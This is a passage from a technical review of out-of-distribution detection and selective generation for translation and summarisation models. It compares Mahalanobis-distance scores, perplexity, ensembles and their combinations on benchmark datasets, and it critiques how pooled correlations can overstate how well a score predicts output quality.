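Outside the law set, RMD's AUROC is always 0.786 or higher. Perplexity does not exceed 0.657 on any of the nine sets. Ren and colleagues also tested COMET and Prism, another neural model that rates translations without a reference. Both need a large network of their own, and their AUROCs as OOD detectors ranged from 0.435 to 0.724.

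On the law set, input RMD scores 0.389, so the detector tends to rank legal text as *more* familiar than text from the training source. Hofmann and colleagues got 0.301 in 2026, so the result is not specific to one training run.

The model also translates the law set best. The set's BLEU score is 53.8, 12 points above that of held-out in-domain text, and its BLEURT score is 0.781, compared with 0.674. The training sample contains 48.8% of the law set's distinct single words and 45.4% of the in-domain holdout's. The law set's combined overlap of 7.7% is close to the holdout's 8.3% and far above that of any other OOD set.

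Ren and colleagues suggest that overlap in surface features may contribute to the low scores on legal text, and the other eight sets in the table support this. The four with an overlap of 4% or less have an input RMD of at least 0.943, while the four with an overlap of 4.3% to 5.1% have an input RMD of 0.798 to 0.866.

The problem seems to lie more with the label than with the detector. Legal text counts as OOD here only because of its source, like a CNN report that could pass for a BBC article. An operator who wanted to keep out poor translations would have no reason to block these sentences. If legal documents had to be kept out of the system for another reason, such as liability, RMD could not do it, and a simple topic classifier would work better.

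### The choice of background and of embedding

Every RMD depends on the background corpus. Ren and colleagues tested this for translation by replacing ParaCrawl with C4 pages split into sentences. Most results changed little, but input RMD rose from 0.866 to 0.916 on one of the two sets of news discussions and fell from 0.959 to 0.924 on IT text. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of background, and add that the datasets rank in the same order with both.

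The second claim does not match their figures. With ParaCrawl, IT text is the second easiest set to detect from the input, and with C4 it is the fourth easiest. The medical set and the 2014 news set also swap ranks.

The largest change came on the law set, where input RMD fell from 0.389 to 0.269. Plain MD, which uses no background, gives 0.511 there, so subtracting the background distance pushes the result below chance. This would happen if legal sentences lie even farther from general web text than ordinary in-domain sentences do. Both background corpora are broad web crawls, so the experiment shows that one such crawl can replace another, but it does not test a narrow or poorly matched background.

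An operator must also choose between the input and the output embedding. Ren and colleagues observed that output scores work better for summarisation and input scores for translation. On CNN/DailyMail, RMD scores 0.958 with the output embedding and 0.828 with the input embedding. They suggest that the output score is more sensitive here because failed summaries, with their repetitions and irrelevant sentences, look very different from reference summaries.

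For translation, the advantage of the input embedding is small and depends on the method. Input RMD outperforms output RMD on eight of the nine sets, but never by more than 0.034. With plain MD, the output embedding does better on every set except law. A translation follows its source closely, so its embedding probably adds little to the input embedding once the background distance has removed the noise. A translation service therefore loses almost nothing by using input RMD, and can reject a sentence before translating it. A news summariser that relies on RMD has to generate the summary first to get the better score.

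## Deciding when to withhold an output

A service that refuses every out-of-distribution input can lose useful outputs. For example, PEGASUS fine-tuned on BBC news summarises many CNN articles well. Ren and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the quality of each output, so that a service could withhold only the poor ones, an approach they call selective generation. The service can hide the generated text or switch off the summary feature for that document. It can also pass the input to a human expert, an option that *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) mentions.

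Withholding an output is all or nothing, so it suits a one-sentence summary better than a long text. For long texts, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes splitting the output into small pieces of content and replacing the doubtful ones with more general statements.

### Human ratings and perplexity under shift

Automatic measures of summary quality are hard to compare across datasets because each dataset has its own style. XSum's reference summaries are typically one sentence long and CNN/DailyMail's have several, so even a good one-sentence summary of a CNN article shares few words with its reference. Ren and colleagues therefore relied mainly on human judgement. They took 100 texts each from XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, to rate PEGASUS's summaries from 1 to 5, considering how informative, faithful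 and fluent each one was. Three workers rated each summary, and its quality score was the median rating divided by 5.

The average human rating was 0.698 on XSum, 0.624 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.450 on Reddit TIFU and 0.376 on SAMSum. ROUGE-1, by contrast, falls by more than half between XSum and CNN/DailyMail, from 0.474 to 0.226, and is higher for SAMSum than for Reddit TIFU. The three human ratings of a summary had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale, depending on the dataset, which limits how well any score can predict them.

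For translation, the quality measure was BLEURT, on the in-domain holdout and the nine OOD sets.

Training lowers a model's perplexity on good reference texts, so low perplexity should indicate good output, but the strength of this relationship varies by dataset. The Kendall correlation between low perplexity and high ratings is 0.256 on XSum, 0.186 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.081 on Reddit TIFU and 0.068 on SAMSum. With 100 summaries per dataset, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of up to about 0.13 in either direction, so the Reddit TIFU and SAMSum results are indistinguishable from zero.

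This decline is weaker in translation. The correlation between perplexity and BLEURT falls from 0.309 on in-domain text to about 0.22 on the medical, Koran, IT and subtitle sets, but rises to between 0.337 and 0.389 on the other five OOD sets. Perplexity is therefore still useful for judging translation quality under many shifts.

### Combining perplexity with distance

Ren and colleagues expected perplexity and distance scores to complement each other. They regard perplexity as a measure of ambiguity in the task, for instance when several next words would work equally well, and distance as a measure of missing training data.

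Their simpler combination adds percentile ranks:

$$\text{PR}_{\text{sum}}(x)=\text{PR}_{\text{perplexity}}(x)+\text{PR}_{\text{RMD}}(x),\qquad \text{PR}(x)=100\cdot\frac{R(x)}{N}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the position of $x$ when all $N$ scores in a batch are sorted from lowest to highest. An output that ranks 20th for perplexity and 95th for RMD has a sum of 115. Outputs with the highest sums are withheld first. Ranks are necessary because the raw scores have very different ranges.

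This method needs no quality labels, but it needs a batch. In a live service, texts arrive one at a time, so the operator has to rank each new score against those of a stored set of texts. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues call this quantile scaling in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024). If the stored set contains only BBC articles, almost every Reddit story and chat dialogue will get an RMD rank near 100, and the differences between them disappear. A sample of past traffic preserves more of these differences, but the operator must update it when the traffic changes.

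The other combination is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. Ren and colleagues fitted it on a random 10% of the data, with ROUGE-1 or BLEURT as the target. The fitted regression can score a single text without a batch. But the 10% came from the same mixture of datasets as the test data, so it included labelled examples of every kind of shift in the test. An operator would need reference summaries or translations for the unfamiliar inputs the service will receive, and these are seldom available in advance.

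### The quality-versus-abstention curve

To compare scores, Ren and colleagues sort all outputs by predicted quality and remove the worst fraction $\alpha$, the abstention rate. They then plot the average true quality of the remaining outputs against $\alpha$. A useful score removes bad outputs first, so the curve rises early, whereas random removal leaves it roughly flat. The area under the curve summarises the result.

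The table gives these areas and the pooled Kendall correlation, calculated with all datasets in one ranking. The sign is set so that a positive correlation means the score predicts quality in the right direction.

| Score | Summaries: correlation | Summaries: area | Translation: correlation | Translation: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.300 | 0.458 | 0.286 | 0.627 |
| Input RMD | 0.336 | 0.466 | 0.195 | 0.623 |
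| Output RMD | 0.385 | 0.474 | 0.170 | 0.618 |
| Factual consistency | 0.381 | 0.469 | – | – |
| COMET | – | – | 0.336 | 0.644 |
| Prism | – | – | 0.301 | 0.638 |
| Rank sum, input RMD | 0.358 | 0.468 | 0.361 | 0.647 |
| Rank sum, output RMD | 0.415 | 0.478 | 0.356 | 0.646 |
| Linear regression | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.352 | 0.645 |

The combined scores perform best on both tasks, and the label-free rank sum does about as well as the regression. For translation, the rank sum outperforms COMET, which takes much more compute, although the difference in area is only 0.003.

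RMD alone predicts translation quality poorly. It beats perplexity only when the system withholds more than 65% of its translations, which would be impractical for most services.

The areas can be used to rank the scores within a column, but they don't show how close any score comes to the best possible result, because they evidently cover only part of the range of abstention rates. Random removal over the full range would give an area of about 0.537, the average rating across the four summarisation sets, and every area in the summarisation column is smaller than that.

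Later work usually reports the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which solves this problem:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

The oracle removes outputs in order of their true quality, from worst to best. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than random removal, and a negative value is worse than random. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) measures PRR only up to an abstention rate of 50%, since rejecting every output is impractical.

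### Pooled and within-dataset correlation

Kendall's correlation compares pairs of outputs, and pooling datasets adds pairs whose outputs come from different datasets. Four sets of 100 summaries form 79,800 pairs, 75% of which are cross-dataset pairs. With ten translation sets of equal size, the share is 90%. A score can therefore achieve a high pooled correlation by ranking the datasets correctly, even if it cannot tell good outputs from bad ones within any dataset.

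Suppose a summariser handles four news articles and four chat dialogues, and two scores predict the quality of its summaries. A higher score means better predicted quality.

| Summary | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News 1 | 90 | 7 | 8 |
| News 2 | 80 | 6 | 5 |
| News 3 | 70 | 5 | 4 |
| News 4 | 60 | 8 | 1 |
| Chat 1 | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| Chat 2 | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Chat 3 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
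| Chat 4 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

Score A correctly ranks all the news above all the chat, but within each source it orders only half of the pairs correctly, a correlation of 0. Score B orders each source perfectly, a correlation of 1, but does no better than chance on pairs that mix the sources. Of the 28 pairs, A gets 22 right and 6 wrong, so its pooled correlation is $(22-6)/28\approx 0.57$. B gets 20 right and 8 wrong, which gives 0.43, so A has the higher pooled correlation even though it is useless within each source.

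A's advantage has some practical value. If the service must withhold half of the eight summaries, A keeps the four news summaries, which have an average quality of 75, while B keeps a mixture that averages 65. But if the service receives only the news articles, withholding half the summaries with A leaves the average at 75, the same as showing everything, while doing so with B raises it to 85.

The within-dataset correlations from the human ratings show which case applies to RMD. The means are unweighted averages of the four datasets.

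| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Mean | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.148 | 0.300 |
| Factual consistency | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.251 | 0.381 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.190 | 0.385 |
| Rank sum, output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.415 |
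| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.264 | 0.422 |

Input RMD behaves almost exactly like score A. Its pooled correlation of 0.336 comes from separating the datasets, and it predicts almost nothing within them. Output RMD is also nearly useless on XSum, but it tracks quality on the three shifted sets, probably because a failed summary looks unlike a normal one. Adding output RMD to perplexity raises the mean within-dataset correlation from 0.148 to 0.251. Part of the gain for summaries is therefore real, although the factual-consistency model does equally well within datasets and better on XSum.

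For translation, however, adding input RMD to perplexity does not improve the average correlation with quality within datasets. Averaged over the ten sets, the correlation is 0.300 for perplexity alone and 0.299 for the rank sum of the two scores. The pooled correlation rises from 0.286 to 0.361. If the sets are equally large, this gain comes entirely from pairs from different sets, for which the correlation rises from about 0.28 to 0.37. On some sets the combination lowers the correlation. It falls from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran set, where input RMD alone has a correlation of −0.071 with quality, and from 0.225 to 0.154 on IT text.

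COMET has a higher correlation than the rank sum on eight of the ten sets, but a lower one when the sets are pooled, because it is worse at ranking outputs from different sets against each other. An operator who translates only one kind of text would usually do better with COMET, if they have enough compute to run it.

Researchers who evaluate translation metrics have had the same problem. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes correlations over all translations at once from correlations within groups, and *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites evidence that pooling can make comparisons unfair. The 2024 WMT contest included a "sentinel" metric that uses only the source text, which a sound evaluation should rank low, as *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) explains. Input RMD also uses only the source, so it can't be used to choose between two translations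 of one sentence, but it can still help a service decide which sentences to leave untranslated.

### What holds for mixed traffic

When a service receives many kinds of text at once, it is sensible to withhold the worst kinds first, and the rank sum does this well. As the abstention rate rises, it withholds outputs for Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and keeps almost all the XSum and CNN/DailyMail summaries until it has withheld about 30% of all outputs. Among the translations, it withholds the Koran, MTNT and subtitle sets first and the in-domain and law sets last. This is also roughly the order of their average quality, from worst to best.

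The policy depends on the model handling unfamiliar text badly. The law set fits this pattern, since RMD rates it as familiar and the model translates it best. The 2014 news set does not fit as well. Its translations have an average BLEURT score of 0.731, against 0.674 for the in-domain holdout, but input RMD tends to rate the set as unfamiliar, which counts against those translations.

The benefit of combining an OOD score with perplexity also depends on what share of the inputs is OOD. Ren and colleagues drew the same number of rated summaries from each dataset, so three quarters of them were OOD. If 95% of a service's requests are in-domain, both texts are in-domain in about 90% of the pairs being ranked. On XSum, the in-domain dataset, the rank sum of the two scores has a correlation of 0.250 with the ratings, against 0.256 for perplexity alone, so the combination adds nothing for most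 of this traffic. It can still flag the occasional chat dialogue. A summariser moved entirely to CNN articles would gain more, because the combination raises the correlation on those articles from 0.186 to 0.350.

### Later tests with large language models

Experiments since 2024 have mostly used general-purpose language models and measured selective generation one dataset at a time, and distance scores do badly under these conditions. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets, including XSum, SAMSum and CNN/DailyMail. With averaged embeddings, MD and RMD had a PRR close to or below zero in most cases, and gave meaningful scores only on a set of school mathematics problems.

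Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores for identifying outputs with unsupported statements. They tested three models on four tasks, one of which included summaries with human annotations. MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this may be because a false statement still comes from the same generator and need not look unusual in its hidden states. On the task that included summaries, the number of output tokens beat every uncertainty score for one of the models, with an AUROC of 0.75.

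These results agree with the near-zero correlations on XSum, but they do not refute the finding for mixed traffic because they do not cover it. The distance scores may also have performed worse because they were fitted to too little data. Vashurin and colleagues and Agnimo and colleagues both set aside 1,000 training examples per dataset. Each hidden state in a model such as Mistral 7B has 4,096 numbers, so a covariance matrix fitted to 1,000 averaged embeddings has no inverse without some correction.

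Ren and colleagues considered perplexity a good predictor of quality on in-domain text, but later results are less favourable. Vashurin and colleagues found that most scores based on output probabilities were near or below random on XSum, for both Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of only 0.111 between the output probability of a smaller model, Bloomz 560M, and summary quality on XSum. Quality is easier to predict for translation, probably because translation leaves less freedom in wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) reports that an entropy score based on several sampled outputs from Llama reached a PRR of 0.323 on translation and 0.033 on summarisation.

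In tests by Vashurin and colleagues, the methods that scored best on XSum generate several outputs and measure how much they differ. These methods are not lightweight. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that such methods add 315% to 700% to running time.

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a regression on quality labels, which kept the extra time to between 5.3% and 7.6%. The regression's inputs are the probability of the whole output and the Mahalanobis distances of individual output tokens, taken from many layers. They measured summary quality with a version of ROUGE and with AlignScore, a neural model that rates how well one text supports another. With AlignScore as the quality measure, the regression reached a PRR of 0.408 on SAMSum, compared with 0.308 for perplexity. On CNN/DailyMail it reached only 0.016, compared with 0.242 for perplexity.

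The regression also performs worse when its training labels come from a different dataset. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on other datasets and tested it on SAMSum, its PRR by ROUGE fell from 0.383 to 0.207. The probability of the whole output, which needs no training, scored 0.452 on the same test.

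## Mahalanobis distance against ensembles

Mahalanobis distance (MD) needs one trained model and one pass over the input. Earlier detectors for translation models often ran several models, or the same model several times, and measured how much the results differed. Models with slightly different weights should agree on a familiar sentence, because training constrains its translation, but they can diverge on an unfamiliar one. These methods are too slow to count as lightweight, but they were the standard baseline. In a direct comparison in 2023, MD outperformed them on most datasets.

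### Disagreement between sampled translations

Dropout randomly switches off units of a neural network at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input several times, so each run uses a slightly different network. Under a Bayesian reading, these networks approximate draws from the range of weights that the training data allow.

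Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?* (Dutch for "What did you say?"), applied this to translation. They wanted the variance of the outputs, but one sentence cannot be subtracted from another. They therefore used BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how far two translations $y_i$ and $y_j$ overlap, and took the squared shortfall from 1 as the squared distance. For $N$ sampled translations of an input $x$, the score is

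$$\text{BLEUVar}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\text{BLEU}(y_i,y_j)\big)^2$$

Suppose three translations have pairwise BLEU scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Subtracting each score from 1 and squaring the result gives 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. Every pair counts twice, once with each translation as the reference, so if BLEU is the same both ways the total is 1.86. Three identical translations would score 0. Ten translations form 90 ordered pairs, so their maximum total is 90, which becomes 9,000 because Xiao and colleagues multiply the total by 100.

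Xiao and colleagues trained a German-English Transformer on 4.6 million sentence pairs and tested it on 3,000 German and 3,000 Dutch sentences. Dutch shares many words with German, so it can pass for German to someone who knows neither language. With ten samples per sentence, a histogram of BLEUVar scores showed the two languages clearly separated, while scores based on output probability overlapped much more. They did not report an AUROC for this test, but they gave average BLEUVar scores by sentence length, which ranged from 1,503 to 2,794 for German and from 4,772 to 7,043 for Dutch. Dutch sentences of every length therefore scored higher on average than German sentences of any length.

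A German sentence about a pilot project in Nevada scored 0, and all the printed samples gave the same translation. A Dutch sentence about debtor countries scored 8,617, and its sampled translations broke down in different ways, with strings such as "rivalrivalrival" and "bankrbankrbankr".

A high BLEUVar score does not always mean a bad translation. A German sentence meaning that vegan dishes are for everyone scored 3,122, although nearly all of its printed translations were acceptable. They began with "Basically" or "Essentially" and differed in small words, which BLEU counts as disagreement. This should be a bigger problem for summaries, where acceptable wordings vary more. On in-domain English-German sentences, where the model had plenty of training data, the ordinary beam-search score predicted which translations were good slightly better than BLEUVar did.

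### Total uncertainty and mutual information

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, used one ensemble of ten large Transformers for English-German and another for English-French. Each member started from different random weights. At each step, the ensemble averages the next-token probabilities of its $N$ members:

$$\bar p_t(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}p_m(v\mid y_{<t},x)$$

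The entropy of this average, $H[\bar p_t]$, is the total uncertainty about the next token. It can be high for two reasons. Several next words may be equally good, which Malinin and Gales call data uncertainty, or the models may not have learned what to do with such an input, which they call knowledge uncertainty. Mutual information isolates the knowledge part by subtracting the average entropy of the individual members:

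$$I_t=H[\bar p_t]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}H[p_{m,t}]$$

If two models with a two-token vocabulary both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the mutual information is 0, because their predictions are identical. If one instead gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is still 0.69. But each model alone has an entropy of only 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37.

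For a whole output, exact values would require a sum over every possible sequence. One approximation averages the token-level values over the output. Another uses the probabilities of the complete candidates $y_b$, of length $T_b$, that beam search returns:

$$\text{TU}(x)=-\sum_b\frac{\pi_b}{T_b}\log\bar p(y_b\mid x),\qquad \pi_b\propto\bar p(y_b\mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

The weights $\pi_b$ add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the less probable candidates count. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, their weights are 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, but about 0.53 and 0.47 at a temperature of 10. Malinin and Gales found that the higher temperature improved OOD detection for translation. With a single candidate, this score is the logarithm of the perplexity under the ensemble.

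A sequence-level estimate of mutual information requires separate samples from every member. Malinin and Gales therefore introduced reverse mutual information, which uses only the candidates that the ensemble has already generated:

$$\text{RMI}(x)=\sum_b\frac{\pi_b}{T_b}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\log\frac{\bar p(y_b\mid x)}{p_m(y_b\mid x)}$$

The ensemble score is high when individual members typically give the ensemble's output a much lower probability than the ensemble as a whole does. The members compute the probabilities it needs during beam search, so the score requires no computation beyond running the ensemble.

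The table gives the AUROC for the English-German ensemble, with news sentences as in-domain data. The LibriSpeech set contains audiobook transcripts, and the shuffled set contains the news sentences with their tokens in random order. The last column is a disagreement score like BLEUVar, computed from each ensemble member's best translation.

| Input | Total uncertainty, tokens | Total uncertainty, sequence | Mutual information, tokens | Reverse mutual information, sequence | BLEU disagreement |
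|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.660 | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.651 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.808 |
| French | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 | 0.468 |
| German | 0.408 | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.361 |

Total uncertainty performs far below chance on French and German input, scoring both as more familiar than English. Measures of knowledge uncertainty perform much better but are still unreliable. On German input, the English-French ensemble reached only 0.389 with mutual information and 0.678 with reverse mutual information.

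BLEU disagreement is also below chance on both languages. This differs from the Dutch experiment because the models handled foreign input differently. The German-English model turned Dutch into varied nonsense, while Malinin and Gales saw their ensemble copy foreign input straight to the output. Ten copies of a sentence agree perfectly, so a score based on differences between outputs doesn't flag the input.

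The scores rank differently for predicting the quality of in-domain translations. On English-German, sequence-level total uncertainty reached a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.458, compared with 0.289 for reverse mutual information. Reverse mutual information is the better detector of unfamiliar input, so it shows the same trade-off as RMD.

Unlike a distance score, an ensemble also improves the translations. Averaging the ten models raised BLEU on English-German from 28.8 to 30.1. Malinin and Gales also tried an ensemble of ten checkpoints saved late in a single training run. With reverse mutual information, its AUROC was six to seven points lower than the original ensemble's on foreign text (0.732 on French and 0.823 on German) and nearly the same on the other sets. Using checkpoints saves training time, but a service would still have to run ten networks for every sentence unless it trained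 a small predictor to imitate their scores.

### Robust density estimation and the 2023 comparison

In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) compared these methods with plain MD, which uses no background data. They computed MD from the averaged last-layer states of either the encoder or the decoder.

They also tested robust density estimation (RDE), which changes the MD recipe in two ways:

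1. Principal component analysis reduces each embedding to the directions in which the training data vary most.
2. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of training points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means the most compact subset. It estimates the mean and covariance from these points, so that a few odd training texts cannot distort them.

A one-dimensional example, where the determinant is just the variance, shows the effect of the second step. Suppose the training values are −1, 0, 0, 1 and 20. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 64.4, so a new value of 10 has an MD of only $6^2/64.4\approx 0.56$. The four values with the smallest variance are −1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. With this mean and variance, the new value has an MD of $10^2/0.5=200$.

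The first step is riskier. It would have helped in Ren, Fort and colleagues' photograph experiment, where the directions with the largest variance separated the OOD images. But it also discards deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary, and plain MD gives those deviations the most weight.

For translation, Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned mBART, a 611-million-parameter model pre-trained on text in 25 languages, on English-German and English-Russian news data. For summarisation, they fine-tuned BART, which has 139 million parameters. Each ensemble had five members. Single-model scores are averaged over five random seeds. They used five ensembles for each summarisation dataset but only one for each translation direction, so the ensemble results for translation have no measure of spread.

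The main single-model baseline was normalised sequence probability. For one output, it equals 1 minus the inverse of perplexity, so it ranks inputs in the same order as perplexity. The tested version averages this score over the beam-search candidates. A related score, which Vazhentsev and colleagues call maximum sequence probability (MSP), uses only the most probable candidate. Other papers use MSP to mean maximum softmax probability.

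### Translation results

The OOD inputs were shuffled test sentences, French news sentences, LibriSpeech transcripts and Reddit comments. The table gives the AUROC of the main scores. Its two ensemble columns show sequence-level total uncertainty and token-level mutual information, the ensemble scores that Vazhentsev and colleagues plotted.

| Model and input | Sequence probability | BLEUVar | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, mutual information | Encoder MD | Decoder MD | Encoder RDE |
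|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English-German* | | | | | | | |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| French | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Reddit | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| *English-Russian* | | | | | | | |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
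| French | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Reddit | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

On the English-German model, encoder MD performs best on all four sets. Its biggest lead over sequence probability is on French, where it scores 0.92 against 0.37.

On the English-Russian model, encoder MD scores lower than sequence probability on three of the four sets: 0.74 against 0.87 on French, 0.86 against 0.97 on LibriSpeech and 0.72 against 0.79 on Reddit. Its average over all four sets is 0.82, against 0.88 for sequence probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ. The English-Russian training set is about ten times larger (62 million sentence pairs against 5.9 million) and may contain more varied text, which would widen the Gaussian and bring unusual inputs closer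 to it.

The paper's summary of these results is more favourable to MD than the full table in its appendix. According to the text, MD scores almost perfectly on LibriSpeech and shuffled input for both models and outperforms every ensemble method there. This is wrong for the English-Russian model on LibriSpeech, where several ensemble scores reach 0.95 or more and MD reaches only 0.86. RDE has the near-perfect score there. According to the text, the density methods are also only slightly behind for the English-Russian model on French and Reddit, but on French MD is 0.14 below the best score.

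The text also says that most ensemble methods did worse than chance on French with the English-German model, but in the table seven of the fourteen ensemble scores are below 0.5. The best ensemble method scored 0.86, close to MD's 0.92. It uses token-level reverse mutual information and gives more weight to ensemble members that assigned higher probability to the preceding tokens. This method does not appear in the paper's plots, and it would have been a poor choice for the English-Russian model, where it scored 0.45 on French.

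The ensembles in this comparison may be weaker than those of 2020. All five members started from the same pre-trained mBART, so they are likely to disagree less than ten models trained from scratch. On shuffled English-German input, mutual information reached 0.967 in 2020 but only 0.77 here. The ensemble's total uncertainty brought almost no benefit over single-model sequence probability, with an AUROC within 0.02 of the single model's on all eight sets.

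The two LibriSpeech results are also weak evidence about detecting spoken English. The sample inputs that Vazhentsev and colleagues print, such as "HE HAD BROKEN INTO HER COURTYARD", are entirely in capitals. Capitals change how the tokeniser splits words, so the encoder receives unusual token sequences whatever the sentence is about. A one-line check for upper-case text would detect this set perfectly. The Reddit comments have no marker this obvious, and no score in the table exceeds 0.79 on them.

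### Confident copying

The English-German model often copied French sentences into its output instead of translating them. For example, it returned "Son côté humain est ressorti", raconte-t-il ("His human side came out", he says) unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty from sequence probability was 0.05 for this sentence and the encoder MD was 0.97. The model also poorly translated the in-domain English question "So what?" as "Was also?", but here the uncertainty from sequence probability was 0.99 and the MD was 0.39.

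Copying produces high probabilities because it makes the next token easy to predict. Once a model has copied the first few words, the source sentence determines the rest, whereas a real translation allows several wordings at many steps. Models may learn to copy from web-crawled training data, where some sentence pairs have the same text on both sides.

An experiment by Malinin and Gales shows that copying, not the foreign language itself, causes the inverted scores. They fed fixed output texts to the decoder and read off the probabilities, instead of letting the ensemble generate. When the English-German ensemble was given German input with the correct English translation as the output, token-level total uncertainty detected the unfamiliar input with an AUROC of 0.983. The AUROC fell to 0.224 when the output was a copy of the input. For token-level reverse mutual information, it fell from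 0.995 to 0.671, which is still above chance.

Encoder MD avoids the problem because the encoder finishes before the decoder starts to copy. Decoder MD is more exposed to it and scored only 0.67 on French. The English-Russian model probably copies French less because it learned to produce Cyrillic text, and French uses Latin letters. That would explain why sequence probability works well on French for that model.

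The English-German model did not copy every French input. It translated "Du chant classique pour adolescents" (classical singing for teenagers) as "Klassisches Gesang für Jugendliche", which has a grammatical error but the right meaning. French was among mBART's pre-training languages, so it is unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data. An operator worried about foreign input could also run a language identifier or flag translations that are nearly identical to the source. Both checks take little compute, but they would miss shuffled or unusual English that the model did not copy.

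### Summarisation results

For summarisation, Vazhentsev and colleagues used XSum and three other datasets, taking each of the four in turn as the in-domain data. AESLC contains emails with their subject lines as summaries, Movie Reviews pairs critics' opinions of a film with their consensus, and Debate pairs arguments with the debate topic. The table shows the AUROC on the 12 combinations of in-domain and out-of-domain datasets.

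| In-domain data | OOD data | Sequence probability | BLEUVar | Ensemble, mutual information | Encoder MD | Decoder MD | Encoder RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | AESLC | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| XSum | Debate | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| XSum | Movie Reviews | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Movie Reviews | AESLC | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
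| Movie Reviews | Debate | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Movie Reviews | XSum | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AESLC | Debate | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| AESLC | Movie Reviews | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AESLC | XSum | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Debate | AESLC | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Debate | Movie Reviews | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
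| Debate | XSum | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

MD is far more consistent in summarisation than in translation. The encoder version reaches at least 0.95 on every combination except XSum with Movie Reviews, where the decoder version does better. RDE with encoder states fails when XSum is the in-domain dataset, perhaps because its reduced embeddings leave out the features that distinguish news from other text.

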